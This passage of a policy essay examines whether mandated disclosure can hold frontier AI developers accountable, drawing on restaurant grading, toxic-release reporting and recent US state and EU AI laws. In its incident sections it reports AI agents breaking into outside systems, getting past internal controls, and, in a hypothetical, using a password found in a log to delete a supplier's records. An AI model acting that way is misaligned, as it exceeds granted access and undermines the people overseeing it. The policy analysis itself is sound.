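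Ho and colleagues believed the finding too. They were planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and wanted to know how large an effect to expect. They extended the five years of hospital data to 1983–2009 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, peaking around 1994. The main cause seems to have been a single egg ranch. Los Angeles began grading restaurants just as the outbreak was dying down.

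The neighbouring counties had the same outbreak without the new grades. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grading in 1998. This produced an apparent drop of about a quarter in those counties, almost the same as in Los Angeles. They also found a fault in the model, which allowed food-related illness and other digestive disorders to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed one shared trend everywhere else. When they fixed this and used the southern counties for comparison, the estimated effect of grading disappeared.

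In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. Grading in Los Angeles may also have made people healthier in nearby counties, which could explain the lack of a significant difference. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect, and that such a spillover would undermine the original comparison.

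The critics have the better argument on illness. They didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that diners responded to the grades. But the hospital data had been the main reason to believe that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003. Without the hospital data, it's harder to tell how much of that increase came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient marking.

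In 2011, another county, Maricopa in Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to publish their grades. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it, possibly because they thought their reputation made it unnecessary. Customers therefore can't rely on silence to identify the bad restaurants, which weakens an argument economists have made that businesses will disclose voluntarily because customers assume the worst about any that stay silent.

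### What factories reported about toxic chemicals

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to AI disclosure because it involves large companies, technical information and harm to people who aren't customers. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. It required manufacturers to publish how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory released to air, water and land.

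Reported releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1999. Fung and colleagues describe several studies that suggest disclosure contributed. When the government first published the figures, the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Another study followed 40 companies whose shares had fallen most. Thirty-two of them reduced their releases relative to revenue. On average, the 40 cut 1.84 pounds per $1,000 of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other companies in the same industries. Some executives had promised large cuts almost a year before the first figures came out, presumably because they expected bad publicity.

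The declines are hard to interpret. Companies reported their own numbers, and some of the reductions came from new ways of estimating releases. Some companies switched to other chemicals, which weren't necessarily less toxic. Pounds are a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of one chemical can be worse than a large amount of another. Newspapers ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which encouraged managers to reduce the weight of their releases. Because the law applied across the country from the start, researchers have no unaffected group of American factories to use for comparison. It remains unclear whether public health improved.

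Home buyers mostly ignored the figures, and the disclosures had no apparent effect on house prices. Regulators and members of Congress did use the figures. They had wanted stricter rules for years but lacked reliable information. The inventory therefore seems to have worked mainly by helping officials who already had power over the companies, and by making executives worry about what those officials would do.

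### A warning that backfired

Disclosure can also make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser had an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Guessers earned more if their guess was accurate, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more if the guess was high.

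Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who benefited from high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 if the guesser knew. Some advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have expected the guesser to discount what they said. Guessers who were warned did discount the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were further from the truth than those of people who weren't warned.

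The participants were playing for small sums and had no reputations to protect, so a company might behave better. But the experiment raises a problem for system cards. Readers know that the developer tested its own model and wants to sell it, and admitting this conflict of interest doesn't help them work out how much to discount the results.

### A law that produced almost nothing to read

New York City began enforcing a law on hiring algorithms in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

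The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no audit online might use no such software, might think its software falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which.

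If a rule lets a frontier AI developer decide in private whether a model is dangerous enough, or a change significant enough, to report, outsiders will not know how to interpret a lack of reports. Requiring the developer to publish a short statement explaining why it considers itself exempt would fix much of this problem, and would at least give outsiders a claim to challenge.

### Seeing without understanding

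Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that people who demand transparency confuse looking at a system with understanding it. Someone could inspect an algorithm's code and learn little about how it behaves once people use it, and the system may change after the inspection. A company can bury the important facts in a mass of documents, and the public may be blamed for failing to act on information it couldn't realistically use. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the whole arrangement around an algorithm, including who runs it, who profits and whom it affects.

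There is good evidence for part of this. Singh (2022) finds that technology companies' disclosures are often too technical and fragmented to help anyone but experts. The problem predates software. Fung and colleagues cite an evaluation of 150 workplace chemical safety sheets, which found that only 11% were accurate in all four areas examined. In another study, workers understood about two-thirds of the information on such sheets.

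The public can benefit from disclosure without understanding all of it. Hardly anyone reads a company's full accounts, but analysts do, and other investors rely on their work. Academics, journalists and evaluators such as METR could analyze AI companies' disclosures in the same way. The chemical sheets confused the workers they were meant for, but in one survey 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals in response. Many of the most useful facts also aren't technical, such as whether a company skipped its own safety test, and readers can understand them without knowing about neural networks.

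This reply works only for facts that someone inside the company understands, and nobody there fully understands why a model behaves as it does. Ananny and Crawford's objection is therefore a reason to prefer Hibbard's "purpose" to his "means", and to ask who uses a model and what the company allows it to do.

### Disclosure without sanctions

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox points out that disclosure is supposed to work through shame, so it may not work on people who are shameless. He distinguishes soft accountability, in which an institution has to explain itself, from hard accountability, which adds sanctions or compensation, and publishing information guarantees neither. He also separates clear transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from opaque transparency, in which the institution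 releases information that is unreliable or tells outsiders little about its decisions.

Fox's objection applies directly to the safety cases that Kokotajlo and Ball propose, since no regulator could reject them. Even in full public view, Anthropic was able to remove most of its pledge about pausing development.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that sanctions often come later, and that disclosure helps bring them about. American banks, for example, have had to publish data on their mortgage lending since 1975, and Congress extended the rule in 1989 to cover the race, sex and income of applicants. Researchers at the Federal Reserve used this data to investigate discrimination, and found that banks rejected minority applicants 7 to 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. Community groups took the data to the banks and demanded changes. The groups had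 influence because a separate law required regulators to consider a bank's lending record before approving a merger.

Between 1993 and 2000, home loans to black borrowers rose by 94% and to Hispanic borrowers by 140%. It's unclear how much of this rise came from disclosure, since the economy was strong and interest rates were low. One study found that most of the increase in lending to minorities came from lenders the merger law didn't cover. Still, the case shows how publication can provide the evidence needed to apply a sanction.

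This reply is consistent with most of what Fox says. Disclosure helped because someone could block a merger. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article on the Toxics Release Inventory and similar programmes, likewise finds that persuasion and market pressure don't drive changes in environmental behaviour, and that disclosure rules backed by a legal mechanism are the most promising. The evidence therefore supports disclosure much more strongly as part of regulation than as a substitute for it.

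### Which conditions AI development meets

Frontier AI does worst on the first premise, that the information is true. County inspectors graded the restaurants, but AI developers mostly test and describe their own models. There's also no common measure like the food labels that let a shopper compare two cans of soup. Each developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests, so a reader can't easily tell which of two companies is taking the greater risk. A badly chosen measure would also cause problems, as the pounds of toxic chemicals did. Companies would train for the test or report whichever number looked best.

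AI companies' disclosures have a better audience than those of most industries, because many skilled outsiders want to read them and will argue about them in public for free. But only some of the people affected can act on what they learn. A business that buys access to a model can switch to a competitor's if it dislikes the safety results. When a developer uses a model internally, there are no customers to switch, and the people at risk are more like the neighbours of a chemical plant than the customers of a restaurant. They need a regulator or legislature to act for them, and most governments have only begun to give their regulators the power to do this for AI.

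Developers clearly want to avoid embarrassment. Several improved their disclosures when the Foundation Model Transparency Index team was about to publish their scores, and OpenAI dropped its terms restricting criticism after the press reported them. But these changes were easy to make. There is much less evidence that bad publicity alone would persuade a company to delay a model worth billions of dollars while its rivals carried on.

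Disclosure also works by repetition. Los Angeles had about 20,000 restaurants, each inspected about twice a year, so owners had many chances to lose customers after a poor inspection and improve. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and the accidents that people fear most might happen only once. Factory workers who learned of a closure 60 days ahead were too late to stop it, and a system card published on release day may also come too late if staff have been using the model for months.

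Early warning of a new capability could be valuable even if it doesn't change the developer's conduct. Suppose a company announces that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Hospitals could install updates sooner, and the government could fund repairs. This would make people safer without holding the company to account, because the company would owe nobody an explanation.

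The benefits of disclosure also have to outweigh the harms. Paperwork is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on a model, so the more serious concern is what a competitor or attacker could learn. That risk depends on what is disclosed. Publishing the principles a model should follow reveals very little, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so voluntarily by October 2024. A detailed safety case might reveal where the safeguards are weak, which is why Kokotajlo and Ball would let companies redact it. But the developer would choose the redactions, and readers couldn't tell whether a passage was removed to protect the public or the company.

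## What the law makes AI developers disclose

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish some of what Kokotajlo and Ball asked for in 2024, but it lets the developers choose what to redact. New York and Illinois have since passed close copies of California's law, but the United States has no federal equivalent. The European Union has a different law, with a lower threshold and much larger fines.

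Under all of these laws, reports of serious incidents go to a government office in confidence. The American laws also define a reportable incident so narrowly that the break-ins OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 may not have qualified.

### Three American laws and a European one

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, or have begun training that will use that many. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

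A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the dangers of internal use. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

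The law also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking a pledge in it can now lead to a fine. But the company writes the framework and can change it. If it removed a pledge, as Anthropic did from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would only have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats much of this word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. SB 315 also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not.

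The EU's AI Act has some rules for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies.

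| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforcement for general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | All providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
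| What the public gets | Safety framework; risk summary at each release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
| What officials get in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Incident reports; technical and safety documents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
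| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who checks | No required outside check | A new state office and a university centre | A private auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million under the European law and $1 million, or about half an hour's turnover, under California's.

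The revenue test leaves a gap in the American laws. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model without counting as a large developer. It would still have to publish basic facts about each released model and report critical incidents, but all three states can fine only large developers.

Governments are mostly outside these laws too. New York's law applies only to people and nongovernmental organisations. California's law, SB 53, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also complain that SB 53 does not cover the systems governments use to score people for welfare or flag them for fraud.

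Companies could accept these terms, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The laws therefore require companies to continue much of what they already did voluntarily. This is useful because some companies had begun releasing models without a system card.

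### Trust but verify

SB 53 doesn't tell developers how to make a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why. AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify their claims.

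The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is convincing but incomplete. A legislature that wrote detailed testing rules in 2023 would probably have required tests that are useless now.

So far, California has mostly trusted what AI developers report rather than checking it. Its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the confidential reports through an online portal, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An incident report has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. SB 53 doesn't entitle the office to the logs, the test results or an interview with the engineers. LawAI's *Whistleblower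 Protections in SB 53* points out that the office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law.

In Bovens's terms, California can punish a company for failing to file a report or for breaking its own framework, but it has little of the power that bank examiners have to question a company about its conduct.

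Ziosi and her co-authors identify several choices that will determine how well the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail is especially difficult because the state fines companies for breaking their promises, so their lawyers will advise them to promise less. The attorney general can enforce a promise to run a named test before every internal launch, but a company can hardly break a promise to "assess risks appropriately". Officials could counter this by setting a minimum level of detail.

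The Carnegie report also wants California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Finding people to do this won't be easy. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

New York is preparing to do more checking. According to The Paypers, large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027. A new office will oversee them, and they will pay its running costs. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate models and help review the frameworks. The new office can also write rules requiring more reporting, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law.

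California may follow. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. These are only recommendations, but they imply that the governor's advisers no longer think disclosure is enough.

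### One incident under four laws

Suppose the agent again deletes the supplier's customer records and the model is still unreleased, but the supplier now works for a hospital and the records include patients' allergies. A nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, and he becomes seriously ill. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 1, 2028, the developer works out what happened. All the state laws will be fully in force by then.

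All three states define a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. They don't define loss of control, so the developer could argue that the agent was only doing its job badly. If it accepts that this was a critical safety incident, it faces these deadlines:

| Law | Latest time to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
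| New York | 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 4 | The new oversight office |
| Illinois | 9 a.m. on Saturday, March 4 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| EU, under the Code | March 6 if it counts as a serious cyberattack; March 16 for serious harm to health | The AI Office |
| California | March 16 | Cal OES |

If other patients are in imminent danger, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

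The reporting period also begins differently in New York and Illinois than in California. Their 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a conclusion. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

The European deadlines might not apply. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use often doesn't count as putting a model on the market. The developer's lawyers would certainly make this argument.

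The public would learn very little from these reports. The three states exempt them from public-records laws. Each state will produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the first summary to cover this incident would be due in January 2029, ten months later. It would be anonymised and aggregated, and officials would have to leave out anything that might compromise a trade secret. A reader might learn that internal use of a model had injured somebody, but not which company was responsible.

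The patient might learn more from an ordinary data breach notice. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters). But that notice would come from the supplier or the hospital, and they may not know whose agent it was.

The original incident, without the patient, might cost the supplier $200,000. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe. The incident might have been reportable even without an injury if the agent had deceived its developer, but it didn't. The developer therefore has nothing to report in any of the three states.

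### The break-ins of summer 2026

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 test these definitions. OpenAI's incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the Claude break-ins to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

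SB 53 was already in force. Neither incident is known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage, so the only category that might apply is deception. That category covers a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring it out.

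Anthropic's incidents probably fall outside this definition, because the company had left the connection open by mistake and the models could get out without tricking anyone. OpenAI's incident comes closer to meeting it, since its agents did get past internal controls. But the state would have to show two things that OpenAI could contest: that the agents deceived the company and didn't merely find a weakness in its defences, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

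This narrow definition was part of a political bargain. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments limited some categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure.

Legislators could expand the definition of a reportable incident to include an AI agent breaking into somebody else's computers. Such a break-in is at least a near miss, and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes because the next crash often has the same cause. There is a decent argument for keeping the definition narrow, since AI agents do odd things all the time and a small state office that received a report of every one would soon be unable to find the serious cases. But adding break-ins would not require companies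 to report every oddity.

Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under federal law to disclose it, unless there is also a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or an industry-specific rule. Americans heard about the July incidents largely because the companies chose to announce them.

### Europe starts asking questions

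European Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that both companies had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, didn't gain its enforcement powers until August 2. The companies may have cooperated because they knew those powers were coming.

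The office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on August 29. It sent formal requests for information about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring to developers it didn't name, though a Commission vice-president reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, and can go on to evaluate the model itself. No American state has given its officials comparable powers over frontier models.

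A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a later security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A break-in that does little lasting damage may not meet it.

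By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Because the duty to report depends on the details of each break-in, regulators can't rely on it for early warning.

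The investigation could still have serious consequences. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

This comes closer to Bovens's definition than anything in the American states, since the AI Office can demand an explanation, judge it and impose a penalty. But as in banking, most of this happens in private. Members of the public can use an online tool to report violations of the Act, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Only businesses that build on a model can file a complaint about those duties. The supplier with the missing records could therefore complain about the developer only if it built products on the developer's model.

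### Trade secrets and the Constitution

All three state laws let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Readers learn more from this description than from an unexplained redaction, but the laws don't require anyone in government to compare the redacted and full versions.

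Illinois comes closest to solving this problem, because its auditors can read the unredacted documents. State officials may see less. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, the developer gives them only a redacted copy of the audit report.

Legislators have a constitutional reason to allow generous redactions. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. Publishing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while federal law promised confidentiality. Publishing data submitted after Congress changed the law was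 not a taking, because the company knew the new terms and still chose to submit the data.

This ruling helps a state that announces its disclosure rules in advance, but companies have a precedent too. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The court refused to let the state make tobacco companies disclose their recipes as a condition of selling cigarettes there. An AI developer can argue that its training data is comparable to those recipes.

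xAI made this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a different California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

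In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own data was distinctive. Because the ruling was preliminary, it didn't settle how the Takings Clause applies to AI, but it suggests that a company can't defeat a disclosure law merely by calling all its data secret.

SB 53 mostly avoids this fight by allowing redactions, but it lets companies make the initial decision about what is secret. A legislature could limit that discretion by listing facts that a company may never redact. A cigarette recipe may be a valuable secret, but it's hard to see how the same could be true of the number of employees with access to an unreleased model, or of whether the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

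### Promises and bills in Washington

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September, AI executives agreed at the White House to a self-regulation pact, formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam groups it with the administration's other voluntary measures.

The accord may still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include false claims about safeguards. The commission could act, for example, if a company announced that outside auditors had checked its models when they hadn't. A company that did nothing and made no claims about its safeguards would face less legal risk.

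Several bills in Congress would replace AI developers' voluntary promises with legal duties. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest federal proposal so far. The bill's requirements depend on a developer's size, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter that is wary of the bill. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

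That organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed, is good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company uses a model internally. This would be a significant improvement on Illinois, where the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, however bad the framework is.

Other members of Congress have different plans. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that a company is taking reasonable care to prevent harm.

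Much of the dispute is about whether a federal law should override state laws, as the FRONTIER Act would in part. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. Londono argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. That argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most technology policy. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, finds in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws are similar enough to have become a national standard in practice. A company that meets New York's deadline and Illinois's audit rule will have done most of what California requires.

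A federal law that overrode state laws but imposed weaker duties would leave the public worse off than it is now. Illinois has tried to guard against one version of this by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard also requires audits at least as strict as its own.

The November elections improved the chances of a federal law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a bill could get the 60 votes it usually needs in the Senate, but expects a presidential veto would be hard to override. He sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract enough support from both parties to override one. The reports could be as confidential as California's, but they would reach elected politicians who can hold hearings.

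### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law is the oldest disclosure regime that applies to AI developers, and in some ways the strictest. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and main risks. Congress created this system in 1933, based partly on Louis Brandeis's principle that the facts should reach investors directly.

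Anthropic had to file one for its stock market listing. In an amended version dated November 10, 2026, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders have long wanted to know how much AI is speeding up its own development, and SB 53 would let a company put much of its answer in a confidential summary.

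Anthropic also had a strong reason to be accurate. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Investors who lose money on a very large share sale could claim billions of dollars. The state AI laws, by contrast, don't let private citizens sue over a misleading safety framework. In California, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

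But securities law protects investors, whose concerns can be very different from everyone else's. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule also concerns attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data. If a developer's agent broke into a small supplier's computers and deleted its records, the loss would be trivial compared with the developer's revenue, and the developer would probably not have to tell its shareholders.

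## What disclosure can leak, and how that affects a race

Suppose a law made the developer publish everything it knew about how its agent deleted the supplier's records. Most of the account would be harmless: the agent found a password in a log file, nobody had told it not to use passwords it found, and no engineer was watching that night. But the account might also help a hacker by revealing which kinds of login the company's monitoring misses, or help a rival by revealing which training method made the agent so persistent.

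In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to this kind of danger, the risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

The definition covers very different harms, from a terrorist learning how to make a lethal virus, which would endanger everyone, to a rival learning how a company trains its models, which may only cost that company money. Companies have a reason to present a threat to their profits as a threat to the public, so anyone judging a request for secrecy should ask whom the leak would hurt.

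### Five things a disclosure might reveal

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, point out that an AI system has many parts, including weights, code, training data and operating records, and that each can be more or less open, so a system need not be wholly open or wholly closed. Safety disclosures can be broken down in a similar way. The speeds in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

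| What gets out | Who gains most | How fast | Can the developer withhold it and still publish what matters for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | People with suitable hardware who couldn't afford the training | Almost at once | Yes |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals with the staff and computing power to use them | Weeks to months | Mostly, unless the safety argument depends on how the company trained the model |
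| Test results | Rivals, who learn how far ahead the developer is, and criminals looking for a capable model | At once | Partly. The test questions and dangerous answers can stay private, but the result is what people need to know |
| Security arrangements | Thieves and hackers | At once, until the developer changes them | Mostly. It can describe the level of protection without the details |
| The bare fact that something is possible | Capable rivals who weren't sure it was worth trying | Months to years | No, if the new ability is itself the danger |

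Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A world-class laboratory might have made the discovery anyway, and an amateur can't use it. A scientific insight mainly helps strong researchers who were already close to it, code helps weaker researchers, and model weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

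The bare fact that something is possible is the hardest information to handle. As Bostrom observes, a country that sees a rival's nuclear bomb explode knows that a bomb can work, even without a blueprint. Announcing major new capabilities, as Kokotajlo and Ball propose, would reveal this kind of fact. The harm is probably small in frontier AI, where rivals already expect most new capabilities and are working towards them.

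### The argument for secrecy

Anyone who wants frontier research kept secret has to defend four claims. The first is that other people don't have the knowledge and wouldn't soon get it some other way. The second is that they could use it if they had it. The third is that the result would be more harm than good, either because attackers would gain more than defenders or because rivals would catch up and everyone would then cut corners. The fourth is that the developer can't remove the harmful part and publish the rest.

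The claim about attackers and defenders came up in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that in computer security, publishing a flaw often gets it fixed. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

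Shevlane and Dafoe think software security is the wrong model for the critics to borrow. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users' computers automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Criminals have used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. In the extreme case, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone protect themselves from one.

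They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only the effect on security, not the other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account. Their conclusion is strong for biology, where a defence may take years, but weaker for AI that finds flaws in software, because the software's maker can fix those flaws quickly if it hears about them first.

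Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose the leader has built an extremely powerful system and needs six more months to make it controllable. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a few weeks ahead, the delay would let a less careful rival overtake it. With such a small lead, it would also struggle to adopt any safeguard that made its system much slower.

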